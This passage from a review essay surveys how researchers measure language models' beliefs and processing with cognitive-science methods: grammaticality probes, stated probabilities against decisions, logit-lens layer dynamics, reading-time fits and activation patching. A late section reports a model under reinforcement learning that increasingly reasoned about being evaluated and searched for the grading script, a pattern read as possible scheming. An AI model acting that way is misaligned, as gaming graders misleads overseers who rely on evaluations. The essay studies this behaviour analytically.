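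Implausible content made little difference either. When Li and Kim built a probe from plausible sentences and tested it on nonsensical ones, accuracy fell by an average of 1.06 points. Probes built from one kind of grammatical contrast worked on an average of 56% of grammatical test sets, but on only 11% of sets that contrasted other properties, such as truth or plausibility. In strings like "These dogs likes to jump", the signal appeared at "likes", where the error becomes apparent, but not at "dogs".

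The probes also transferred between languages. Wang and colleagues found that a probe trained on English vectors from Gemma 2 9B raised the AUC on Swedish sentences from 0.66 to 0.83. But string probability was better than the probes at choosing between matched Dutch sentences in all four models they tested. Li and Kim found little loss in transfer from English in Llama models but a large loss in Qwen3 4B.

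This is better evidence of a stable property than a probability difference alone. There is no obvious reason why a probe trained on randomly shuffled newspaper sentences would detect a wrong reflexive pronoun unless the two kinds of error have something in common inside the model. But the model may not use this information when it assigns probabilities. To test that, researchers would have to change the vector along the grammatical direction and see whether the token probabilities changed, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with the numbers in a sum. Li and Kim adjusted the probe's direction in one experiment, but they did not change the model's own computation.

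Probability comparisons are still useful when probes are available. On matched pairs, Li and Kim's probe ranged from 13.4 points worse than probability to 6.9 points better, and it compared best in the larger models. Some grammatical contrasts were easier to detect with the probe in nearly all models, and others with probability.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

A probability that a model writes in its answer is different from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. A model that writes "30%" might have given the token "30" a probability of 0.9 or 0.2. The written figure may also be unrelated to the decisions the model makes.

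Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this connection in medical diagnosis. They described a patient to a model and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same description and had it diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and crying and fever in children. They ran the 200 cases in each task five times.

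If the stated probability p is the belief behind the decision, two things should follow. The first is sufficiency, which means that once you know p, the model's action a tells you nothing more about the patient's true condition θ:

P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p)

A model might give each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and diagnose the disease in 40 of them and not in the other 60. If the 30% reflects all the information the model took from the patients' descriptions, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 45% of the first group and 20% of the second have it, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability left out.

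The other condition is monotonicity, meaning that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. The researchers don't have to know how much weight the model gives a missed diagnosis, because they can check whether any consistent set of preferences would produce the observed pattern.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the statistical test of sufficiency. Using the action as well as the stated probability to predict the patient's condition reduced the squared error by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 4.9% to 6.2% for the other models. Monotonicity was clear in nine of the 16 combinations and possible in another six, but Llama 4 Scout violated it on the fever task.

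Yamin and colleagues describe a failure of sufficiency as an agent knowing more than it says, but random variation could explain some of these failures. The stated probability may be a noisy measurement. If a model reasons a little differently each time, its diagnosis is in effect a second measurement for the same patient, and two noisy measurements usually predict better than one. The diagnosis could then improve the prediction even if the model has no unstated belief.

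The researchers also reworded the request for a probability, telling the model that they would score its answer by squared error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed substantially more, so its stated probabilities depended more on the wording.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

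In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 prompts about each case. They tested whether one hidden number per case could account for all the answers, rather than treating any single answer as the belief. Like the medical study, which Wilder also worked on, theirs used only the models' written answers.

There were 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average result. Three prompts asked how likely this was, and 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decisions came in three framings that should lead to the same choice:

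- A threshold. Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20%.
- A bet. Accepting wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Costs. Missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

The bet breaks even at 20% because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1, and the costs also balance at 20%. Other versions used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

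Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number z and treat it as the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no prompt j, they fitted

logit P(yes) = α(j) + β(j) × logit(z)

where logit(p) is ln[p / (1 − p)]. The slope β shows how sharply the decision depends on the belief. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β, which gives its actual threshold. To fix the scale, the researchers required the model's stated probability to equal z on average.

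Suppose the bet above has α = 1.7 and β = 2. Then −α/β is −0.85, which corresponds to a threshold of 30%, although the payoffs imply 20%. With a belief of 25%, this model would usually turn the bet down. It could be applying a stricter threshold to the same belief, even though it would appear to contradict itself.

The weaker models did show shifts like this. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was a bet, and their thresholds differed between framings that should have been equivalent. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructions and largely free of framing effects. The kidney-disease prompts always listed screening the patient or accepting the bet first, so a preference for the first option could have moved some thresholds. But a preference that was equally strong in every framing wouldn't explain why bets differed from the rest.

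For the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder could estimate z from the likelihood questions and use it to predict the decisions, or estimate z from the decisions and use it to predict the likelihood answers. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Representing the belief with two numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve them. For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

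They also tested whether the predictions would carry over to a framing that they hadn't used to fit the formula. They fitted it to two of the three framings, with α and β now shared between them, and predicted decisions in the third from

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where τ is the threshold implied by the instructions. In other tests they fitted the formula to two subject areas and predicted the third, or changed the framing and the area together. For the strongest models, the AUC stayed close to 1 and the formula accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions. It did much worse for the weaker models, because a threshold estimated in one framing was a poor guide to the next.

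The belief depends partly on the reasoning the model writes before answering, so it isn't entirely fixed by the model's weights. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five different pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. Such variation could make a single stated probability fail the sufficiency test.

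### Predicting an unseen framing

Predicting answers under an unseen framing is a useful test because almost any set of answers can be summarised after the fact. A researcher who estimates a preference from one prompt and checks it against the same prompt cannot tell an effect of the preference from an effect of the wording. If the estimate also predicts answers to a prompt with different instructions, it must reflect something the two prompts share.

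The same test would work for log-odds margins. Suppose three questions have margins of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 under one wording, and 1.2, 0.2 and −1.3 under another. The second wording lowers every margin by 0.8, so the differences between questions stay the same. If the first question has a margin of 3.0 under a new wording, the other two should be about 2.0 and 0.5. Margins of 2.1 and 0.4 would be good evidence of a stable preference, even though the third question has changed sign. Margins of −1.0 and 2.5 would suggest that the earlier pattern depended on the wording. Some wordings also stretch or compress the margins, so a researcher would need to estimate the new scale from several questions before predicting the rest.

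The grammar studies apply the same reasoning to sentences. Their probes generalize to new kinds of error and new languages, whereas Smolin and Wilder make predictions about the same cases under new instructions. Only tests that change the instructions deal directly with task framing.

Successful prediction across framings rules out an artefact of one framing, but not an artefact that all the framings share. Long sentences tend to have low total probabilities under any instruction, so a measure that tracked only length would also predict results across framings. Researchers have to control for each rival explanation separately, as Li and Kim did when they built a probe from improbable grammatical sentences. Successful prediction would not show that a model is sincere, either. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and still pass their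 tests.

A failed prediction is ambiguous too, because Gemma 3 4B may have no stable belief about a patient's kidneys, or it may have one but handle betting odds badly. Offering it the same bets on the roll of a fair die would help distinguish these explanations, because the probability is known and the bets test only its decision rule.

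## Following a prediction through the layers

A model's output probabilities come from its last layer, but researchers can also estimate what it would have predicted if it had stopped at an earlier one. They call the changes in this prediction during a forward pass layer-time dynamics. These could be a better counterpart to human response time than latency or trace length, because the layer at which an answer settles might depend on difficulty, while the time per token doesn't. A model also can't add layers to a forward pass the way it can pad a reasoning trace with extra text.

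### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W × norm(h(ℓ)))

Here h(ℓ) is the running vector after layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and W is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a 12-layer model given the input "A B C A B". The lens might show "C" among the 20 most likely tokens for the first time at layer 6 and ranked first by the last layer.

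The main problem is that W fits the last layer's vectors, and earlier layers may store the same information in a different form. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* calls this representational drift. The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects each vector before applying W:

corrected h(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + A(ℓ) × h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)

Researchers train the matrix A(ℓ) and the vector b(ℓ) separately for each layer to make the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The model's own weights don't change. If A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) are zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

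The correction can make a large difference. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens had an accuracy of 0.05 to 0.08 in the middle layers, while a trained lens reached 0.30 to 0.36. The trained lens also showed one computation starting six layers earlier than the logit lens did. But a trained lens may predict the final answer from information that the model has not yet combined, or never uses. Both lenses show at most what information can be recovered from a layer.

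### Time to decision and change of mind

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used the logit lens to look for a pattern that psychologists have proposed in people, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first and the right one then overrides it. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, for example, but Chicago is much better known. At each layer, the researchers calculated the log-odds margin between the first tokens of the two answers. In an imaginary model with six layers, the margins in favour of Springfield might be:

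| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.4 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

They derived several measures from such a sequence:

- Time to decision is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead, in this case layer 5. If the right answer never leads, it is the last layer.
- Change of mind is how far the margin recovers from its lowest point, ignoring anything above zero. Here it is 2.0. If the final margin had been −0.5, it would be 1.5, and if Springfield had led throughout, it would be 0.
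- Uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction at each layer. The researchers added it up across the layers and also noted where it fell fastest. A model that stays undecided until late has a higher total.

Hu and colleagues tested 18 base language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two image classifiers. The tests covered six domains: recalling capitals, choosing capitals from two options, classifying animals, overcoming gender stereotypes, judging syllogisms and recognising distorted pictures. In the five text domains, they compared items that had a tempting wrong answer with items that didn't. France is an item of the second kind, because few people would think of Marseille as its capital.

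The models' predictions generally settled in later layers on the tempting items. They also shifted more from one answer to the other, except on the gender and syllogism items. On the tempting capital-city items, OLMo 2 13B on average favoured the famous city in its middle layers and the real capital at the end. GPT-2 favoured the famous city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout.

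The researchers then tested whether such measures predict human behaviour. For the recall task, they recorded every keystroke as 56 people typed the capitals, so hesitation could show up in deleted letters as well as response time. The animal data came from an earlier experiment in which 108 people clicked on a category while software tracked the mouse. Someone classifying a whale might start towards "fish" before turning to "mammal".

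The baseline regression predicted each human measure from four properties of the model's final layer: its entropy, the rank and log-probability of the right answer, and the margin. Adding a single measure of layer-time dynamics improved the prediction in many cases, both with this baseline and with one that used a middle layer.

The intermediate layers therefore seem to contain information about human processing that is missing from the final probabilities, but it is hard to tell how much. Hu and colleagues count any Bayes factor above 1 as an improvement, which is a lenient standard. They also tried many combinations of models, layer measures and human measures, and in many the layer measure explained almost none of the variation. Larger models predicted people's behaviour better on syllogisms and on choosing capitals, but worse on animals.

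### Tempting answers and common words

Chicago might also lead in the early layers simply because it is a common word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four open-weight models and found that early layers mostly predict very common tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. A common token is the best guess before a model has taken in much of the context. The lens itself could have caused this result, so the researchers trained new versions that learned from the most common token a thousand times less often. That token still dominated the early layers' predictions.

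The tempting answer could lead in early layers because it is a more common word, without any conflict between intuition and reflection. "Chicago" is presumably more common in text than "Springfield", and "fish" more common than "mammal". This explanation also fits well with the two domains where tempting items didn't produce a larger change of mind, the syllogisms and the gender items. Their answers are "valid" or "invalid" and "man" or "woman", so the tempting answer isn't consistently the more common word.

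Word frequency wouldn't explain why the models' answers still tended to settle in later layers on those items. Researchers could separate the two effects by measuring the margin at each layer after a neutral prompt and subtracting it, as others have done for final answers.

### Surprisal and reading times

Reading times allow a more precise comparison with people, because surprisal theory predicts that each word takes extra time to read in proportion to its surprisal. Suppose each bit of surprisal, or halving of the word's probability, adds 4 ms. A word with a probability of 1/8 would then take 8 ms longer to read than one with a probability of 1/2.

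For a long time, better language models gave better estimates of what readers expect. But several recent studies have found that surprisal from the largest models fits reading times worse than surprisal from small ones, such as the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. This is partly because large models predict rare words too well, so these words have low surprisal even though they slow readers down.

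In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers had been looking at the wrong layer. They calculated surprisal at every layer of 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. For each layer, they measured how much adding surprisal improved the fit of a regression that already included word length and frequency. The table shows some of these improvements, averaged over the models, in log-likelihood multiplied by 1,000.

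| Human measure | Lens | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button presses (Natural Stories) | Logit | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Gaze duration (Dundee) | Logit | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Maze task (Natural Stories) | Logit | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| N400 (UCL) | Logit | 57.5 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 32.3 |
| N400 (UCL) | Tuned | 11.3 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 29.5 | 37.1 |

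In the first row, people pressed a button to reveal each word. Gaze duration is how long the eyes stay on a word the first time they land on it. In the Maze task, people choose which of two words can continue the sentence. The N400 is a brain signal that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears.

Early layers fit button presses and gaze durations best, while late layers fit the Maze task best. At each model's best layer, larger models generally fit the human data as well as smaller ones or better, except in the Maze task on the Natural Stories texts, where they still did worse. In a further test on eye movements in 13 languages, the best layers tended to be later than in English, and larger models still did worse in several languages.

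Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers match fast human responses and late layers match slower ones. The last two rows of the table are a problem for this idea. They use the same brain data and differ only in the lens, but the best fit is in the earliest layers with the logit lens and in the last layers with the tuned lens. The two lenses agreed on most of the other datasets.

The early layers also may not be doing anything sophisticated. The researchers found that surprisal from these layers resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous one. They think this may be why the early layers fit the human data, since people have limited working memory and don't use the whole context either. But the baseline regression didn't include bigram surprisal, so a bigram model might have produced much of the same improvement.

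### Sentences that mislead the reader

Predicting from nearby words fails on garden-path sentences, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Most readers first assume that the girl did the feeding, and realize only at "remained" that someone fed the lamb to her. They slow down much more at that word than they do in the clearer version, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm".

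In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of difficult sentence, with 24 pairs of each kind and button-press data from over 2,000 people. They estimated from ordinary sentences how surprisal relates to reading time, then used this relationship to predict the slowdown at the critical word in the difficult ones.

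The early layers predicted almost no slowdown, perhaps because "the lamb remained" looks fine without the rest of the sentence. Later layers did better. In Pythia 12B, the correlation between a layer's depth and its fit to reading times around the critical word was 0.88 in sentences like the one about the girl and −0.83 in the clearer versions. The results were similar for most models and sentence types.

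The researchers conclude that ordinary reading resembles the early layers, while difficult syntax requires the later ones. But even predictions from the later layers underestimated how much difficult sentences slow readers down. The researchers also measured how much a model's prediction changes between the first and last layers. This change helped predict reading times in general, and sometimes improved on predictions from surprisal alone, but it accounted for less than 10 ms of the slowdown on difficult sentences.

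*Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the eye movements of 368 people with 409 sets of surprisal values from different language models. When readers carried on past the critical word of a garden-path sentence, the ambiguity had slowed them by an average of 17 ms on that word, close to the 12 ms that GPT-2 predicted. When readers went back instead, the ambiguity added 313 ms before they got past the word, and no model predicted more than 29 ms.

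Better estimates of surprisal are unlikely to close this gap. Even under generous assumptions, explaining the time that rereading adds at the following word would take a surprisal difference of about 34 bits between the two versions of a sentence. In the model that came closest to meeting those assumptions, the highest surprisal of any word in the experiment was 25 bits. Larger models also predicted smaller effects. Timkey and colleagues expect that surprisal from intermediate layers would fit forward reading better but still miss most of the rereading. This is plausible, because going back to reanalyse a sentence is an extra operation that people carry out only when something has gone wrong, and a forward pass has no equivalent.

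### Deep-thinking tokens

Layer-time dynamics can also be applied to reasoning traces. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose counting only the tokens whose predictions settle late. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each token in the trace, use the logit lens to get a prediction from every layer.
2. Measure how far each prediction is from the final one with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 (in bits) for distributions that don't overlap.
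3. Find the first layer where this distance is 0.5 or less. The token settles there.
4. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the network, count the token as a deep-thinking token. For gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later.
5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the length of the trace to get the deep-thinking ratio.

Words such as "and" often settle early, while the results that follow "+" or "=" settle late. Across eight model settings and four sets of mathematics and science questions, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.69 for the ratio and −0.59 for the number of tokens.

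These correlations look stronger than they are because the researchers sorted the traces into five groups and correlated only the group averages. Accuracy is also a strange standard for a measure of effort, since people usually take longer on questions they are more likely to get wrong. If the groups mixed easy and hard questions, we would expect a good measure of difficulty to correlate negatively with accuracy, as token count does.

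Better evidence comes from comparing answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer each question 48 times, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.7% with about half the computation. But they calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each answer, by which point a model has usually done little more than restate the problem. Using the whole answer was no better (94.0%). The ratio may therefore identify promising ways to begin, and be a poor measure of how hard the model worked afterwards.

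Dividing by the length of the trace can also change which answer appears to have taken more work. In one example, a correct answer had 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% were deep-thinking tokens, while a wrong answer to the same problem had 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% were. The correct answer had the higher ratio, but the wrong one had more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens in total, about 3,900 compared with 700.

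### Framing, and the freedom to choose a layer

Looking at earlier layers doesn't avoid the effects of framing, because the prompt changes the vectors at every layer. Chen and colleagues saw such an effect when they changed only the effort setting in gpt-oss-120b's system prompt. Higher effort lowered the deep-thinking ratio and raised accuracy, even though a higher ratio was associated with higher accuracy within each setting. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens at high effort, and warn that ratios may not be comparable between settings.

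The answer format can also affect when a model appears to decide. Gupta and colleagues found that models answering multiple-choice questions first raise all the permitted answers to the top of the ranking, usually in the first half of the network, and only then choose between them. When Pythia 6.9B labelled film reviews as positive or negative, "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer. A negative review would therefore tend to produce a late decision and a switch from "positive" to "negative", however easy it was to classify. The time to decision could likewise differ between a question with lettered options and the same question with a written answer, even if the model could answer both equally well.

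The researcher has to choose a lens, a layer and a way of summarising the changes, and each choice is another chance to find a good fit by luck. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy for gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME when they measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The correlation was −0.70 when they used a related formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

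Choosing the best layer also favours large models, because they have more layers to choose from (the models in the 2025 reading study had between 6 and 64). Kuribayashi and colleagues partly answer this objection. For larger models and data on button presses and gaze durations, typically about 80% of the intermediate layers did better than the best last layer of any model in the same family, so the result doesn't depend on a few layers that did well by chance. With the tuned lens, however, the share was below half for several models. They leave open how to find the best layer automatically. One solution would be to choose it using one group of readers and texts, then test it on another.

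### Changing the layers

A prediction read from a layer may play no part in producing the answer. Researchers test this by intervening, most often with activation patching. They overwrite the vector at a chosen layer with one saved from a run on a different prompt, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with sums. If the answer changes, the saved vector contained something that the later layers use.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) did this with a model that plays a board game, using 100 pairs of nearly identical positions with different best moves. Overwriting the vector at layer 25 of 28 with the one from the other position in the pair made the model choose that position's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with a vector from an unrelated position. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The middle layers contained information about whose turn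 it was, but pushing the vector along the direction that encoded it didn't change the move either. Someone who only read out the middle layers could have mistaken this information for part of the decision.

Patching has also confirmed a result from the tuned lens. Gupta and colleagues took vectors from a model while it was labelling reviews and inserted them while it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. The switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens had shown the model starting to choose between the options. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that even the uncorrected logit lens was good at predicting which layers would change a model's behaviour when a vector was added to them.

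The experiment closest to the human comparison uses syllogisms, which both people and models judge partly by whether the conclusion is believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) identified a direction in the vectors of two Qwen models that distinguishes plausible statements from implausible ones. Adding this direction to the vectors in some late layers changed the models' judgements of whether arguments were valid. This is stronger evidence of interference than an early lead for the tempting answer, because the experiment produced the effect by changing the vectors directly.

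A patch can succeed at a later layer than the one where the model worked out the answer. By the last few layers, the vector largely contains the finished answer, so overwriting it will often copy that answer across. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied models that had learned contradictory facts and found that patching had the most effect in the last few layers of all four models. It concludes that the conflict arises there, but the same result could occur if the model had settled the conflict earlier and the last layers only passed on the outcome. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) tested what layers do by skipping them. The results indicated that the first half of the network combines information from the context, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. A token may therefore settle late because its probability needed fine adjustment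 rather than because it required deeper thought.

Patching can also test the effect of framing directly if the two prompts differ only in framing. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compares a plain question with one in which the user states an opinion, and finds the layer where the predictions differ most. It then inserts the plain question's vector into the run with the opinion, and vice versa. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses a similar design for instructions not to say a particular word. Researchers can use this method to trace a framing effect to particular layers, and then check whether a measure taken before those layers is less sensitive to the wording.

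The same approach could test whether an early lead for "Chicago" is related to how hard the question is. Researchers could remove the part of the vector that favours "Chicago" in the middle layers and let the rest of the network run. If the model then settled on "Springfield" in an earlier layer or by a larger margin, and the gain was largest for the capitals that people are slowest to recall, the early lead would be a plausible counterpart to interference in human recall. If the predictions in later layers did not change, the early lead would probably be a by-product of word frequency or of the lens.

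## Whether the model knows what is being tested, and how to control for it

A language model has probably read about many of the experiments that researchers give it. For decades, psychology textbooks have described Shepard and Metzler's finding that response time rises linearly with the angle of rotation, so a model that writes longer traces for larger rotations may be reproducing a published result. Pylyshyn suspected only that human participants used their knowledge of how long events take, and most of them hadn't read the research on imagery. Psychologists could also ask people afterwards whether they had guessed the hypothesis. Asking a model is less useful, because it may know the result even if that knowledge didn't affect its answers.

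A model could match a human result because it has memorised the answer to a particular item. It could also recognise the type of experiment and reproduce its well-known result, even when the items are new. Or it could tend to respond that way whether or not it recognises the item or the experiment. Researchers can test for memorised answers by rewriting the items, and for recognition of the experiment by varying whether the prompt names it.

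### Naming the experiment

In August 2026, researchers released experiments that gave language models classic psychology tasks with either the textbook content or invented content of the same structure. The prompt named the experiment in half of the trials and presented the same task as a routine exercise in the other half.

The conformity task comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. A participant judges which line matches another in length after several people working for the experimenter all give the same obviously wrong answer. People go along with the group about 37% of the time. In the version for models, the wrong answers appeared in a transcript, and the invented content consisted of strings of made-up symbols instead of lines.

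The anchoring task tests whether an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. A score of 0 means no pull, and 1 means the estimate moves all the way to the number. People score about 0.49. The gain–loss task measures how much more often the model chooses a safe option over a gamble when the wording describes outcomes as gains rather than losses. For people, the difference is about 0.50. The sunk-cost task measures whether money already spent makes the model more likely to continue a failing project (about 0.35 for people).

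| Task and model | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Conformity, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Conformity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Anchoring, gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Gain–loss wording, gpt-oss-120b | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost, gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

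Naming the experiment made gpt-oss-120b conform in most trials, but had no such effect on the two Llama models. When gpt-oss-120b conformed, it sometimes wrote down the correct answer and then explained that it was following the group, so in those trials it hadn't misjudged the lines. But the name "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity", which the model may have taken as an instruction. The researchers hadn't yet tried giving the task a wrong name, such as calling it a study of anchoring, which would help to show whether the model was obeying the name or recognising the experiment.

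The gain–loss result is harder to explain as the model following an instruction implied by the name, because a name like "framing" doesn't indicate which wording should favour the gamble. The model probably had to know how the experiment usually turns out. It can't only have been repeating a memorised answer, since the effect was larger with invented content. But there was only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may not mean much.

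Anchoring depended on whether the model had learned the answer, not on the name. For an invented quantity, the number in the prompt was the only information available, so using it may have been reasonable.

Memorised content mattered more for Llama 3.3 70B than for gpt-oss-120b. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of invented ones, while gpt-oss-120b conformed in 96.7% and 85.8%. A given conformity rate in a textbook experiment can therefore come from recalling that experiment or from a more general response to its name.

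These experiments measured choices, not latency, trace length or token probabilities. They show that a name can change a model's answer, but not that it can change how much the model writes before answering. Only the conformity task used more than one model.

Leaving out the name doesn't make a prompt neutral either. A model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves unstated, and *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) found that what it fills in can depend on the variable the experimenter is changing. Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o mini act as a grocery shopper and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the normal price. When asked what a product had cost last time, the model gave higher figures if the current price was higher, even though a randomly set price should have no connection with the past one. The simulated shoppers' demand also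 rose and then fell as the price increased, while demand among about 1,000 human participants only fell.

Gui and Toubia got better results from every model they tested when they told it how the experiment worked. This counts against hiding the purpose of a timing experiment. If the purpose is hidden, the model's assumption about where a problem comes from can vary with difficulty. A hard problem might suggest a competition and an easy one a school worksheet, and the model might have learned to write longer solutions for competitions.

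### Demand characteristics in training

Demand characteristics, the cues from which people work out what an experiment is about, usually belong to a single experiment. An argument from 2026 holds that something similar can develop over the whole course of a model's training:

1. A model learns from its training text how developers train and evaluate models, including what typical safety tests look like.
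2. This knowledge doesn't give the model any desire for a high score. But when a task resembles a test, the model may reason about what the grader is looking for.
3. No grading scheme is perfect, so an answer aimed at the grader will sometimes score higher than a straightforward attempt at the task.
4. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the higher scores, including the reasoning about the grader.

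The evidence comes from an experimental model that OpenAI studied with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.0% of runs early in a period of reinforcement learning and in 20.6% late in that period. The training was meant to improve the model's capabilities, and nobody had instructed it to reason about evaluation. In some runs it tried to remember similar tests or searched the computer for the grading script.

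OpenAI and Apollo Research interpreted this behaviour as possible scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals of its own. The demand-characteristics argument doesn't require hidden goals. If it is correct, the model would stop reasoning about graders once nothing in the task resembled a test, whereas a scheming model might continue with its plan. The existing data can't distinguish the two explanations, because all the tasks looked like evaluations. The demand-characteristics argument also depends on the model's scores having increased because it reasoned about the grader. That is plausible, but the data don't show it directly.

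Developers now report on such behaviour when they release models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its trace about how it will be graded or rewarded. The company cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider its findings on evaluation awareness.

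A model that recognises a test may write a passage about the grader, which lengthens the trace even if the answer stays the same. If such a passage takes 60 tokens and appears in 20% of traces, the average trace grows by 12 tokens. If it appears in 40% of traces for hard problems and none for easy ones, it adds 24 tokens to the apparent effect of difficulty. Researchers can find these passages by reading the traces, but they will miss any recognition that the trace does not mention.

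### A model trained on the results

Centaur, the model trained to predict how people behave in psychology experiments, is an extreme case of a subject that has seen the data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They then tested it on data from participants they had left out of the training.

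Centaur's average surprisal for these people's choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. This is roughly equivalent to Centaur giving the choice a person actually made a probability of 64%, Llama 56% and the psychologists' models 57%. Centaur also beat both when a familiar task had an unfamiliar story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships, so it hadn't just memorised the wording of the experiments.

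Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's token probabilities to predict response times. By Hick's law, people take longer to respond when the entropy of the possible responses is higher, so choosing among four equally likely buttons (2 bits) should take longer than choosing between two (1 bit). The researchers calculated the entropy of Centaur's predictions and compared it with nearly 4 million human response times. A regression using this entropy accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% for Llama's entropy and 77% for the psychologists' models.

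The weak relationship that Lampinen and colleagues found between margins and response times isn't comparable with these much higher percentages, because Binz and colleagues report a conditional R². This measure also counts variation that the regression explains by letting groups in the data, such as participants or experiments, have their own average times. Some people are slow at everything, so these averages can account for a lot of variation even without a language model. The advantage of 12 percentage points over Llama is more informative, but even that could partly reflect practice, since people may become both faster and more predictable as an experiment goes on.

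Several critics doubt that Centaur's predictions reveal much about human thinking. The best-known objection is that Centaur could repeat 256 digits in the digit-span test. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues also got it to respond in a "superhuman" 1 millisecond. The model presumably wrote this number itself, because reading the weights of such a large model from memory takes longer than that. A response time that a model writes depends entirely on the prompt and what the model has learned about response times.

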